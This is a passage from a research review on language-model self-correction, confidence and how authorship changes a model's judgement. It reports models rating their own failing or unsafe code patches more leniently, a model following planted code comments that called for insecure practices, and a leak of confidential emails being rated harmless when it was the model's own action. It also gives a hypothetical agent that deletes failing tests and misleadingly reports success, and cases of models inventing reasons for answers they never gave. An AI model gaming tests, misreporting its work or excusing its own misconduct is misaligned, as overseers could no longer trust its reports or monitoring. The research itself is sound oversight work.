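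The condition becomes stricter as models improve, so revision with the same $h$ and $c$ can help a weak model but harm a strong one. At 80% accuracy, $h/c$ has to be below 0.25, and at 95%, below about 0.05. A model with 95% accuracy that corrects a quarter of its errors will become less accurate overall if it also changes more than about one in 76 of its right answers to wrong ones.

If a model changes only the answers it flags as doubtful, the ratio depends on how well it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Let $d$ be its detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Let $r$ be the share of detected errors that it corrects, and $s$ the share of wrongly flagged answers that it makes incorrect. Then $c = dr$ and $h = fs$. With the rounded rates used earlier for "Wait", $d = 0.75$ and $f = 0.25$, a model with 95% accuracy benefits only if $r$ is more than about six times $s$. Haiku's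 results show that models do not always limit their revisions to the answers they flag.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measures how often models keep correct answers and how often they fix wrong ones, which correspond to $1-h$ and $c$, and finds that models high in one tend to be low in the other. Some, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, rarely change an answer, so they spoil few correct answers but also fix few wrong ones. Others, such as Llama3-8B-Instruct, often change their first answers, so they fix more errors but also introduce more. A general instruction to be more or less willing to revise may trade one kind of error for the other without improving a model's judgement.

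Developers can try to limit spoiling by separating judgement from repair. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a critic prompt that is neutral about whether the answer is right. The critic may report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake, and it may not write a new answer.

### Prompted self-correction

Early enthusiasm for self-correction ran into this problem. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. They compared this with a version in which software used the correct answers to stop the revision as soon as the model was right. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

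| | First answer | After one revision | After two | Revision stopped when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The last column amounts to setting $h$ to zero, so revision cannot do harm. Several earlier studies reported gains with this kind of help, but an overseer who already has the correct answers does not need the model to revise.

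GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions halved after one revision, so it must have changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so a request to review the answer may push the model towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. After one revision, Llama-2-70B's mathematics score fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one review prompt and to 58.0% with another.

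Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. First, revision uses extra computation, which might achieve more if used another way. On school mathematics, a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model, using the same number of responses, scored 83.0%. Second, some apparent gains came from putting clearer instructions in the review prompt than in the original one. On a writing task, the model scored 81.8% without revision when it was given the full instructions at the start, and revision reduced the score to 75.1%.

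Prompted revision can still improve answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* reports a gain of 2.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same mathematics problems, and a loss of 1.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. But a survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier work that showed prompted models succeeding on general tasks with only their own feedback. It found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, on some tasks unusually suited to it, and after large-scale fine-tuning.

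### Reflection in reasoning models

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them when the final answer is right. These models often reach an answer and then keep checking it without being told to.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer. People checked 100 solutions and agreed with 94% of the marked answers.

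Kang and colleagues defined a reflection as the text between one possible answer and the next. If a model reaches 398, then 408, then 408 again, the first reflection is corrective and the second is confirmatory. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, a category that includes repeating a wrong answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

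These models still gained slightly, repairing more answers than they spoiled, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses. The 2% is not the repair rate $c$, because its denominator includes reflections on answers that were already right. If a model had 80% of its first answers right and gained 3 percentage points from reflection, it must have repaired at least 3 of every 20 wrong answers, or 15%. The method also leaves out corrections a model makes before its first complete answer, such as changing 58 to 68 before adding.

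Training on reflections helps mainly by improving a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest version gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Of this, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better revision.

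A change of approach partway through the reasoning may be a sign that the answer is wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in more than a million solutions to mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. They trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and sampled solutions throughout training. They used GPT-4o to identify the shifts, and its labels agreed well with those of human judges. Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of solutions and did not become more frequent with training. Accuracy was usually lower in solutions that contained a shift.

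A model may change approach more often when a problem is too hard for it, so the lower accuracy does not prove that changing approach caused the errors. The models were also small, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles, whether or not it changed approach.

Reconsideration did help when the experimenters chose when to prompt it. They measured the entropy of a model's token predictions during its first attempt, then had it try again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". When entropy was high, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by 8.41 points. The reason may be that uncertain answers are more often wrong, which leaves more errors for revision to fix. If a model is right on only 30% of its most uncertain answers, revision helps as long as $h$ is less than 2.3 times $c$, a condition that is much easier to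 meet than the one at 95%.

Confirming an answer can do harm if it strengthens a model's belief in a mistake. Liu and colleagues describe research by Lu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their errors through faulty reflection and stated them with high confidence. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found some uncertainty in how models began reflections that only affirmed earlier reasoning, so these passages may contain some doubt that their wording does not express.

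### Doubt without a second attempt

A model that can report doubt does not necessarily work harder on the problem. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate from 0 to 1 how likely they were to solve a problem, and then how likely their finished answer was to be right. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low.

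Cao and colleagues then built software to act on the ratings for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, a small statistical model used the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or try again. On the next attempt, Claude could use the earlier answer, its rating and the stated reason for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, which might have led it back to the same mistake. If there were several attempts, the software used a separate prompt to choose between them without the ratings.

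On 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer reached 52.4%. Results by first confidence rating fit the revision formula well:

| Confidence in first attempt | Accuracy of first attempt | Accuracy with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
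| High | 67% | 64% |

Most of the room for improvement was in the low group, while further attempts at high-confidence answers did slight damage.

How much the ratings contributed is less clear. In a smaller test on 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44.0%, the full system 47.0%, and random retries with the same average number of attempts 45.7%. The confidence interval for the full system ran from 37% to 57%, so this test could not distinguish the effect of acting on doubt from the effect of trying again.

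Models show a similar gap when a question is ambiguous. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they often recognise the ambiguity when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer directly when asked the question itself. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) describes models that abandon answers they have high confidence in and keep answers they have low confidence in. Better-calibrated models were sometimes less consistent than smaller, weaker ones. Even if a model's confidence ratings match its accuracy, an overseer can't assume that it will revise the right answers.

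### Two games without self-reports

A model asked how confident it is may give a plausible number that plays no part in its decisions. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) instead adapted tests for animals, which can show uncertainty by declining a trial. He tested 17 models on difficult scientific and factual questions.

In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 sample questions with feedback on how a simulated teammate did. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. Ackerman had already recorded how the model did when it answered the same questions alone. If the model can use its own confidence, it should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong alone.

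A model could also pass on questions merely because they look hard. To account for this, Ackerman calculated the partial correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it later chose to answer it, removing the influence of topic, question length and similar cues. The correlation was at most 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Few models showed a clear effect on all four sets of questions, although newer models generally did better.

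Earlier correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also used the entropy of the original answer, and its partial correlation with the model's decisions reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Squaring the partial correlations gives the share of the remaining variation in decisions that each measure accounts for, about 9% for earlier correctness and 25% for entropy.

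Models often made poor use of the information they had. Most OpenAI models tended not to delegate, even to a much better teammate. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For example, some models delegated questions that asked for a number even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better partner would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two sets of questions.

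The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, with its earlier answer removed, and a message that the answer was wrong, which may be untrue. It then has to choose a different answer, so it needs to work out what it would have said. Because a new prompt can change an answer by itself, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the message said that the response had been "lost in transmission". If $p$ is the rate of changed answers in the game and $p_0$ the rate in the neutral version, the score is

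$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

A model that changes 10% of its answers in the neutral version and 55% in the game scores 0.5. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

Some of the models may have succeeded without anticipating anything, for example by choosing more randomly. Ackerman checked whether models picked their original second choice and whether their answers became more uncertain. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of the simpler strategies could explain. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, shows that GPT-4o switched to its original second choice on 43.5% of the scientific questions and 73.1% of the factual ones.

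Both games show how weakly a model's uncertainty can influence its choices, even when the task rewards it for using that uncertainty. Neither tests introspective reactivity directly, because in the first the model decides before it answers, and in the second it cannot read its earlier answer. In the Second Chance Game, models changed uncertain answers more often than confident ones, although the instruction to change applied equally to both. So a model that changes its answer after a challenge may have been unsure of its first answer, even if the challenge was false.

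### What a revision reveals about error

A changed answer can be a useful warning that the new answer, as well as the old one, may be wrong. Huang and colleagues found that after two revisions, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the school mathematics problems and changed it on the other 25.3%. Accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points. If $y$% of all problems went from wrong to right, then $(y + 1.2)$% went from right to wrong. Together these cannot exceed 25.3%, so the revisions corrected at most about 12% of all problems.

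Therefore, at most 48% of final answers were correct when the model had changed its answer, compared with at least 84% when it had not. Using a change to predict a wrong final answer would have given an AUROC of at least 0.68. An overseer who assumed that the second answer corrected the first would have missed this warning.

That estimate applies to one old model and one set of prompts. When a model revises almost everything, a change is little evidence that its first answer was wrong. In the earlier experiment, for example, models changed 83% of their initially correct answers. Spontaneous changes are rare, so they can miss most errors. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, the smallest model got about two-thirds of the mathematics problems wrong. If it changed approach in about 6.3% of solutions, those changes could have flagged no more than about a tenth of its errors.

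A model's confidence ratings predict its errors moderately well. When Cao and colleagues had models rate their confidence after answering, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.745 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.737 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.655 for Gemma 4. A high rating was weak evidence that an answer was correct, since a third of Sonnet's high-confidence answers were wrong. These results may not apply to a casual "I think" or "probably", which a model may write out of habit.

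Much of the rating's value comes from identifying hard questions. Gemini's rating before it attempted a problem had an AUROC of 0.818, higher than that of its rating afterwards. Sonnet's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.270 across different problems, but the median standard deviation across attempts at the same problem was only 0.048. The ratings could help an overseer decide which questions to check, but they were poor at showing which of two answers to trust.

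Other researchers question whether stated confidence is a judgement of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence follows how committed a model is to its answer more closely than whether the answer is right. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, challenge the assumption that it reflects the particular model's ability on the question. If either objection is correct, stated confidence could still predict errors, but it would do so less reliably where a model is firmly committed to a mistake or has unusual weaknesses.

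The length of a reflection has the least support as a warning sign. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected less on harder sets of problems, where they spent more of their reasoning on reaching a first answer. A long check after an answer may therefore mean that the problem was easy. But the study compared sets of problems, so longer reflection could still be associated with errors among answers to similar questions.

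A model's explanation of why it changed an answer needs separate checking. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compared six models' explanations of their errors with the same models' accuracy and confidence in other sessions, and found that the explanations did not always match. A model that explains a mistake convincingly may therefore still repeat it.

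## How authorship changes the reaction

A language model may correct an arithmetic error in a user's message but ignore the same error in its own reply. If a user writes that 17 times 24 is 398, the model can correct the error in the reply it has to write anyway, but if the model wrote 398 itself, it has to interrupt its own answer to correct it. Models also tend to rate an action as better or safer when it appears to be their own, and they sometimes deny having written text they wrote. An overseer therefore has to know both whose turn the text appeared in and who wrote it to interpret a reaction or the lack of one.

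### The same error in two turns

Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to isolate how a model's response to an error depends on whose turn contains it. In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the supplied answer is 3. Tsui either prefills this answer in the model's turn and lets the model continue, or puts the same words at the end of the user's message and lets the model reply. In the sample transcripts, the model ended its reply without correcting the error when it was in its own turn, but explained that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

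A model that corrects the user's error evidently knows enough to correct its own. Tsui calls the share of its success that disappears in its own turn the self-correction blind spot:

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

Here "correct" means the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 90 of 100 errors in the user's turn and 30 of 100 in its own, then $B = 1 - 30/90 \approx 0.67$. A value of 0 means it makes no difference whose turn contains the error, and a negative value means the model recovers more often from errors in its own turn.

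Tsui tested 14 open models, all without reasoning training or with their reasoning mode switched off. There were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted mistake in the solution, and 448 harder mathematics problems where a language model had made a genuine mistake. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors from which the models recovered:

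| | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, and an average blind spot of 62.8% on logic and object-tracking problems. Allowing longer answers or more random sampling made little difference.

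The benchmark contains only errors, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A model that disputed everything a user wrote would do well with errors in the user's turn, even if it could not tell errors from correct statements. The two versions also differ in more than the apparent speaker, because a user's message calls for a reply and a finished sentence in the model's turn does not. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the position of the turn, and therefore makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

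### Where the blind spot comes from

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models, without training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui added the words only after errors, so the results do not show how often the words would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

Tsui's explanation is that training data rarely shows an assistant correcting itself. People who write or rate example replies prefer polished ones, and synthetic examples reflect that preference. A model trained on these examples learns that an assistant usually stops after giving an answer.

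To check this, Tsui counted seven expressions in several training collections: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". In five collections used for ordinary chat training, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median counts were 30 and 170. These counts overstate the difference in frequency because they are per example, and reasoning text is usually much longer. "But" and "However" also have many uses besides correcting a mistake.

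Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short samples of reasoning, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the samples were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on both mathematics sets, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than particular answers.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink because a model gets worse at correcting users, as Llama did. After the training, it recovered from 67.8% of the trivial errors in the user's turn, down from 79.7%. But it recovered from 61.9% of those in its own turn, up from 13.6%, so most of the change was a real improvement.

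Models trained to reason had small blind spots, some of them slightly negative. This fits the training explanation and makes the 64.5% average a poor guide to reasoning models.

The turn leaves a measurable trace in the activations. In two small models, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference:

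$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_i^{\text{model's turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's turn}} \right)$$

Tsui then left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the activations, which moved them towards what they would have been if a user had written the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised recovery on school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. At a higher strength, the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had become a user's message.

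Even at that higher strength, the change closed less than half of the gap between the two turns. "Wait" was more effective but hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work largely through a different mechanism. The turn affects whether a model starts to check, but other things do too.

### Errors the models made themselves

The planted errors are off-policy text, and the results are very different for errors that models made themselves. Tsui put wrong answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters into user messages and showed each answer to the model that had written it. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the collection.

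Tsui could not calculate a useful blind-spot figure for these errors. They were in the collections because the models had left them uncorrected, so the recovery rate in the model's own turn was zero by definition. The test instead measures how many of these errors a model catches when they appear to come from someone else, which is between 4% and 11%.

Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the school mathematics errors planted in the user's turn, but from only 9.9% of its own mathematical errors in one collection and 4.3% in another. Some of its own errors were on much harder problems, but when Tsui excluded the competition problems from the first collection, the rate rose only to 12.4%.

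Tsui treats these rates as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, in which case changing the turn could not help. A few corrections might also have been lucky second attempts.

The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many of its own mistakes a model would correct in practice if they were presented as someone else's. Tsui makes the same point, describing the size of the blind spot as a property of the controlled design. The planted errors show that placing an error in a model's own turn can suppress a correction the model is able to make, but this explains few of the real mistakes these small models make. Larger models know more, so they might catch more of their own errors when those errors are presented as someone else's.

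### Rating one's own work

A developer can also ask a model directly to judge what it has done. Khullar and colleagues studied how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated the same action when it was presented in different ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the other formats, the model produced the action itself and rated it either in the same turn or in answer to a follow-up question. The researchers say a model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the action more favourably in either of these formats than in the baseline.

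Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, where a model favours its own output over other models' output. Self-preference can be justified, since a strong model may write better answers. In self-attribution bias, the action and its quality stay the same and only the presentation changes.

In one task, Khullar and colleagues took real software problems from SWE-bench that a weaker model had failed to solve, had a model write a patch for each, and asked for a rating of the patch's correctness. Automated tests determined whether each patch worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn as the patch, and 0.92 in answer to a follow-up question.

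In 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the monitor would therefore misrank about one pair in a fresh context, 11 in the same turn and eight after a follow-up question. The ratings in the last two cases are still informative, but they misrank many times more pairs than in a fresh context.

These figures come from one comparison, not all ten models, and the paper is inconsistent about which model did the rating. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but the chart's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code, with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code as an outsider. The baseline of 0.99 is also very high for predicting whether code will pass its tests, so the size of the drop may not be the same on tasks that are harder for the monitor.

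When the model rated its own patches, the AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. No threshold can correct for this, because the ratings of good and bad patches now overlap. If the model had added two points to every rating, the patches would have stayed in the same order, the AUROC would not have changed, and the overseer could have corrected for the increase by raising the threshold.

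The bias also affected decisions about security. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the code that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and called for unsafe practices, such as database queries that an attacker could manipulate. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, then asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, it was five times as likely to approve a patch presented as its own.

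The paper does not name a model for the fivefold rise, and the ratio alone does not show how many unsafe patches got through. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second would be much worse for a company that relied on the monitor.

In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction also occurred, but were 5 to 10 times less common.

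Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code and found no consistent effect, though this result covers only one model and one task. In some other cases, the bias weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest this may be because the added text made the exchange look less like the model's ordinary output.

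The cause of the bias is unknown. Khullar and colleagues compare it with the way people defend choices they have already made, but similar behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism. They have evidence against the simpler explanation that follow-up questions make models lenient about anything, because the same formats often produced little or no shift when another model had written the code. Something about the model's own text must therefore contribute, perhaps its style or how easily the model can predict it.

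### Why planted text gives different results

Off-policy text had a large effect in Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* but often had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that Tsui tests whether the model reacts without being asked, while Khullar and colleagues ask it to react.

A model in Tsui's test can stop writing and leave the error uncorrected when 398 is in its own turn, but it has to write something when the figure is in the user's message, and checking it is an obvious way to begin. Khullar and colleagues request a rating in every format, so the model has to assess the action wherever it appears. Their request prompts the model to check, much as "Wait" does in Tsui's test.

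On this account, authorship can affect both whether a model checks a text and how it judges it. Placing text in the model's turn can keep the model from checking it, even when someone else wrote it. Once someone has requested a check, placement alone often matters less, but the model may still judge text it produced itself more leniently. One could test this account by asking Tsui's models to rate the planted answers instead of letting them continue. If the account is right, most of the blind spot should disappear.

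Training may also explain part of the difference. Several of the models that Khullar and colleagues tested were reasoning models, and Tsui found little or no blind spot in models of that kind. The pattern has exceptions, since Khullar and colleagues also found clear shifts in a set of computer-use scenarios where none of the actions came from the model being tested.

Authorship can hide a defect only from a model that could otherwise detect it, which explains why two results on models' own errors seem to conflict. Presenting the errors as a user's text helped Tsui's small models only slightly, because they missed most of them whether the errors appeared in the user's turn or their own. A fresh context helped the monitors of Khullar and colleagues a great deal. In that context, their code monitor could rank almost every failing patch below the working ones, so authorship could hide many more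 defects from it.

Khullar and colleagues warn against testing monitors only on fixed examples, because the AUROC was 0.99 for code from another model, even in the formats that presented it as the monitor's own. Such a test would reveal no problem with follow-up questions, and a developer might choose a threshold that misses more defects once the monitor is in use. Asking a model afterwards to confess to misconduct has the same setup as a follow-up question, because the action is in the model's own turn.

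### Saying who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a piece of code mostly did not make it rate the code more leniently. They showed models the same insecure patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A given model's average ratings under these labels were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted by a large amount only when the conversation itself implied that the patch was the model's own.

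Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect of labels. To get material without any writing style, they gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then rated the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

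The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges might therefore have favoured their own selections even without labels. At first they seemed to, as seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, although Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower.

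Most of this self-preference came from differences in quality. Kimi gave its own selections high scores, but so did nearly every other judge. Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to account for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

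They then added labels. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost equally, and described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
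| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted scores by about 0.43 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with scores given without labels, six judges gave higher scores with the "own" label and lower scores with the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised scores with the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores with the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores with both labels, but more with the "other" label.

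The two studies disagree less than it seems. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a ten-point scale is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of labels weak compared with the much larger shifts they found in conversations. Chae and colleagues had 4,800 ratings and carefully matched pairs, so they could detect a small but consistent effect.

The type of judgement probably matters too. No test can settle whether a set of story elements is original, so a label has more room to influence that score than a judgement of whether a database query is secure, which does not depend on who wrote it. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points on a 1-to-10 scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12.

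Other research is also divided about how much self-preference is real. Chae and colleagues describe two findings on the subject. Panickssery and colleagues found that models favoured their own text more strongly when they were better at recognising it, while Wataoka and colleagues attributed the preference to judges favouring text that is easy for them to predict. Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of the measured effect to judges' uncertainty about difficult answers. An overseer who sees a model rate its own work above a rival's should therefore first check whether the work is better.

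Removing the authorship label would not remove self-attribution bias, because a conversation can reveal who wrote the text without one. Labelling work as another model's does not guarantee a neutral judgement either, since several of the judges marked down work labelled this way.

### Disowning

A model can also make the opposite mistake and deny writing text that it wrote. The models in Lindsey's experiment were right to call an inserted word an accident, but a model that always gives this answer is no more informative than one that always accepts the text as its own.

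Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell inserted text from its own. Their test with harmless choices used only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the prefills that went against its preferences, with no false alarms, but four of the eight models flagged almost none.

A model could also react by returning to its usual preference, whether or not it said that anything was wrong. Wang and colleagues found that this was almost unrelated to flagging, with a correlation of only 0.08 across models, types of prefill and the direction of the prefill's argument.

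Within a single model the two can still be related. For prefills in the form of half-finished reasoning, the figures for Opus 4.5 imply roughly this breakdown:

| | Returned to its preference | Followed the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Said that text had been inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Said that the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 changed course in about 69% of the cases it flagged and 38% of those it did not. Flagging helped predict a change of course here, but about half of the changes happened without a flag. When the prefill was the opening of a direct answer, the model flagged the text but followed it anyway in 28% of cases.

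Sometimes the model supplied a reason for an answer it had never given. In one transcript, the inserted reply stated a preference for an open-plan office. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and added, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." A reader would mistake this for a candid account of a change of mind.

Flagging inserted text and changing course seem to depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged it rose by a factor of 4.7, but the rewording had little effect on whether it changed course. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) Text that went against the model's preference raised the odds of a change of course by a factor of about 32 but had a much smaller effect on flagging. This is partly to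 be expected, since a model has little reason to abandon text it agrees with. In Gemini 3 Flash, however, flagging depended on the argument and not on the style.

The highest detection rate may also be partly due to how the experimenters inserted the text. They could not write in Opus 4.5's real reasoning, so they put the false reasoning in the visible reply, behind a tag that the model rarely uses for such questions. When the model explained why it had flagged these prefills, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure, mostly this tag. Such explanations can be wrong about causes, but the tag is easy to spot, and the model could notice it without knowing anything about its own earlier state.

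Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 96% on the same type of prefill when it was allowed to reason before answering, compared with 72% in the same test when it was not. (For a yes-or-no answer like this one, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC.) It also did worse when the question did not mention that someone might have inserted text.

Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations with text from another source and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned without being asked that a turn was not theirs, and they did so rarely. When asked, Opus 4.6 distinguished original turns from replaced ones with an AUROC of 0.80.

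### Credit and blame

Longer transcripts offer more clues, some of which have nothing to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish its own coding transcripts from other models' quite well but was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In one case, their software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence about authorship, and removing them changed its answers.

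Harmful content can also make the results hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of earlier assistant turns that contained serious misconduct. It was right to do so, because all of those turns had been inserted, but without genuine turns for comparison, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. The model may have recognised that it had not written the text, or it may have just rejected behaviour it would not endorse.

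Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to label a coding transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded. This makes a denial of authorship hard to interpret after a failure, which is when an overseer is most likely to ask, because the model may be reacting to the failure and not to any evidence about who made the attempt.

When asked whether it had written coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", including for most of the successful ones it had written. Opus 4.5's lack of false alarms on the preference questions therefore does not predict how Opus 4.6 behaves on coding work.

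## Reactions to harmful output and misconduct

A model can find a mistake in a sum by doing the sum again, but misconduct often involves no calculation to repeat. For example, an agent asked to get a company's program through its tests might delete the tests that fail. It could then truthfully report that every remaining test passes, and it may delete the failing tests again if it retries the task.

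When an agent deletes tests to meet a user's request, whether it reacts depends on how it classifies what it did. Its report may leave out the deletion even if its activations contain the information that the user would object. It may instead treat the deletion as an acceptable way to meet the request, so a later step has no conflict to detect. Or training may have taught it to delete tests because the reward depended only on the number of failing tests. An overseer who sees no reaction can't tell which of these happened.

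### Predicting a refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so asking a model whether it would refuse a request is one way to test what it can tell about harm. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) put 300 requests to four models, each in three wordings. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent the same request in a new conversation and recorded whether the model refused, counting partial refusals as refusals.

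These predictions show whether the model has information that a reaction to harm could use. They are not reactions themselves, because the model has not yet written anything to react to.

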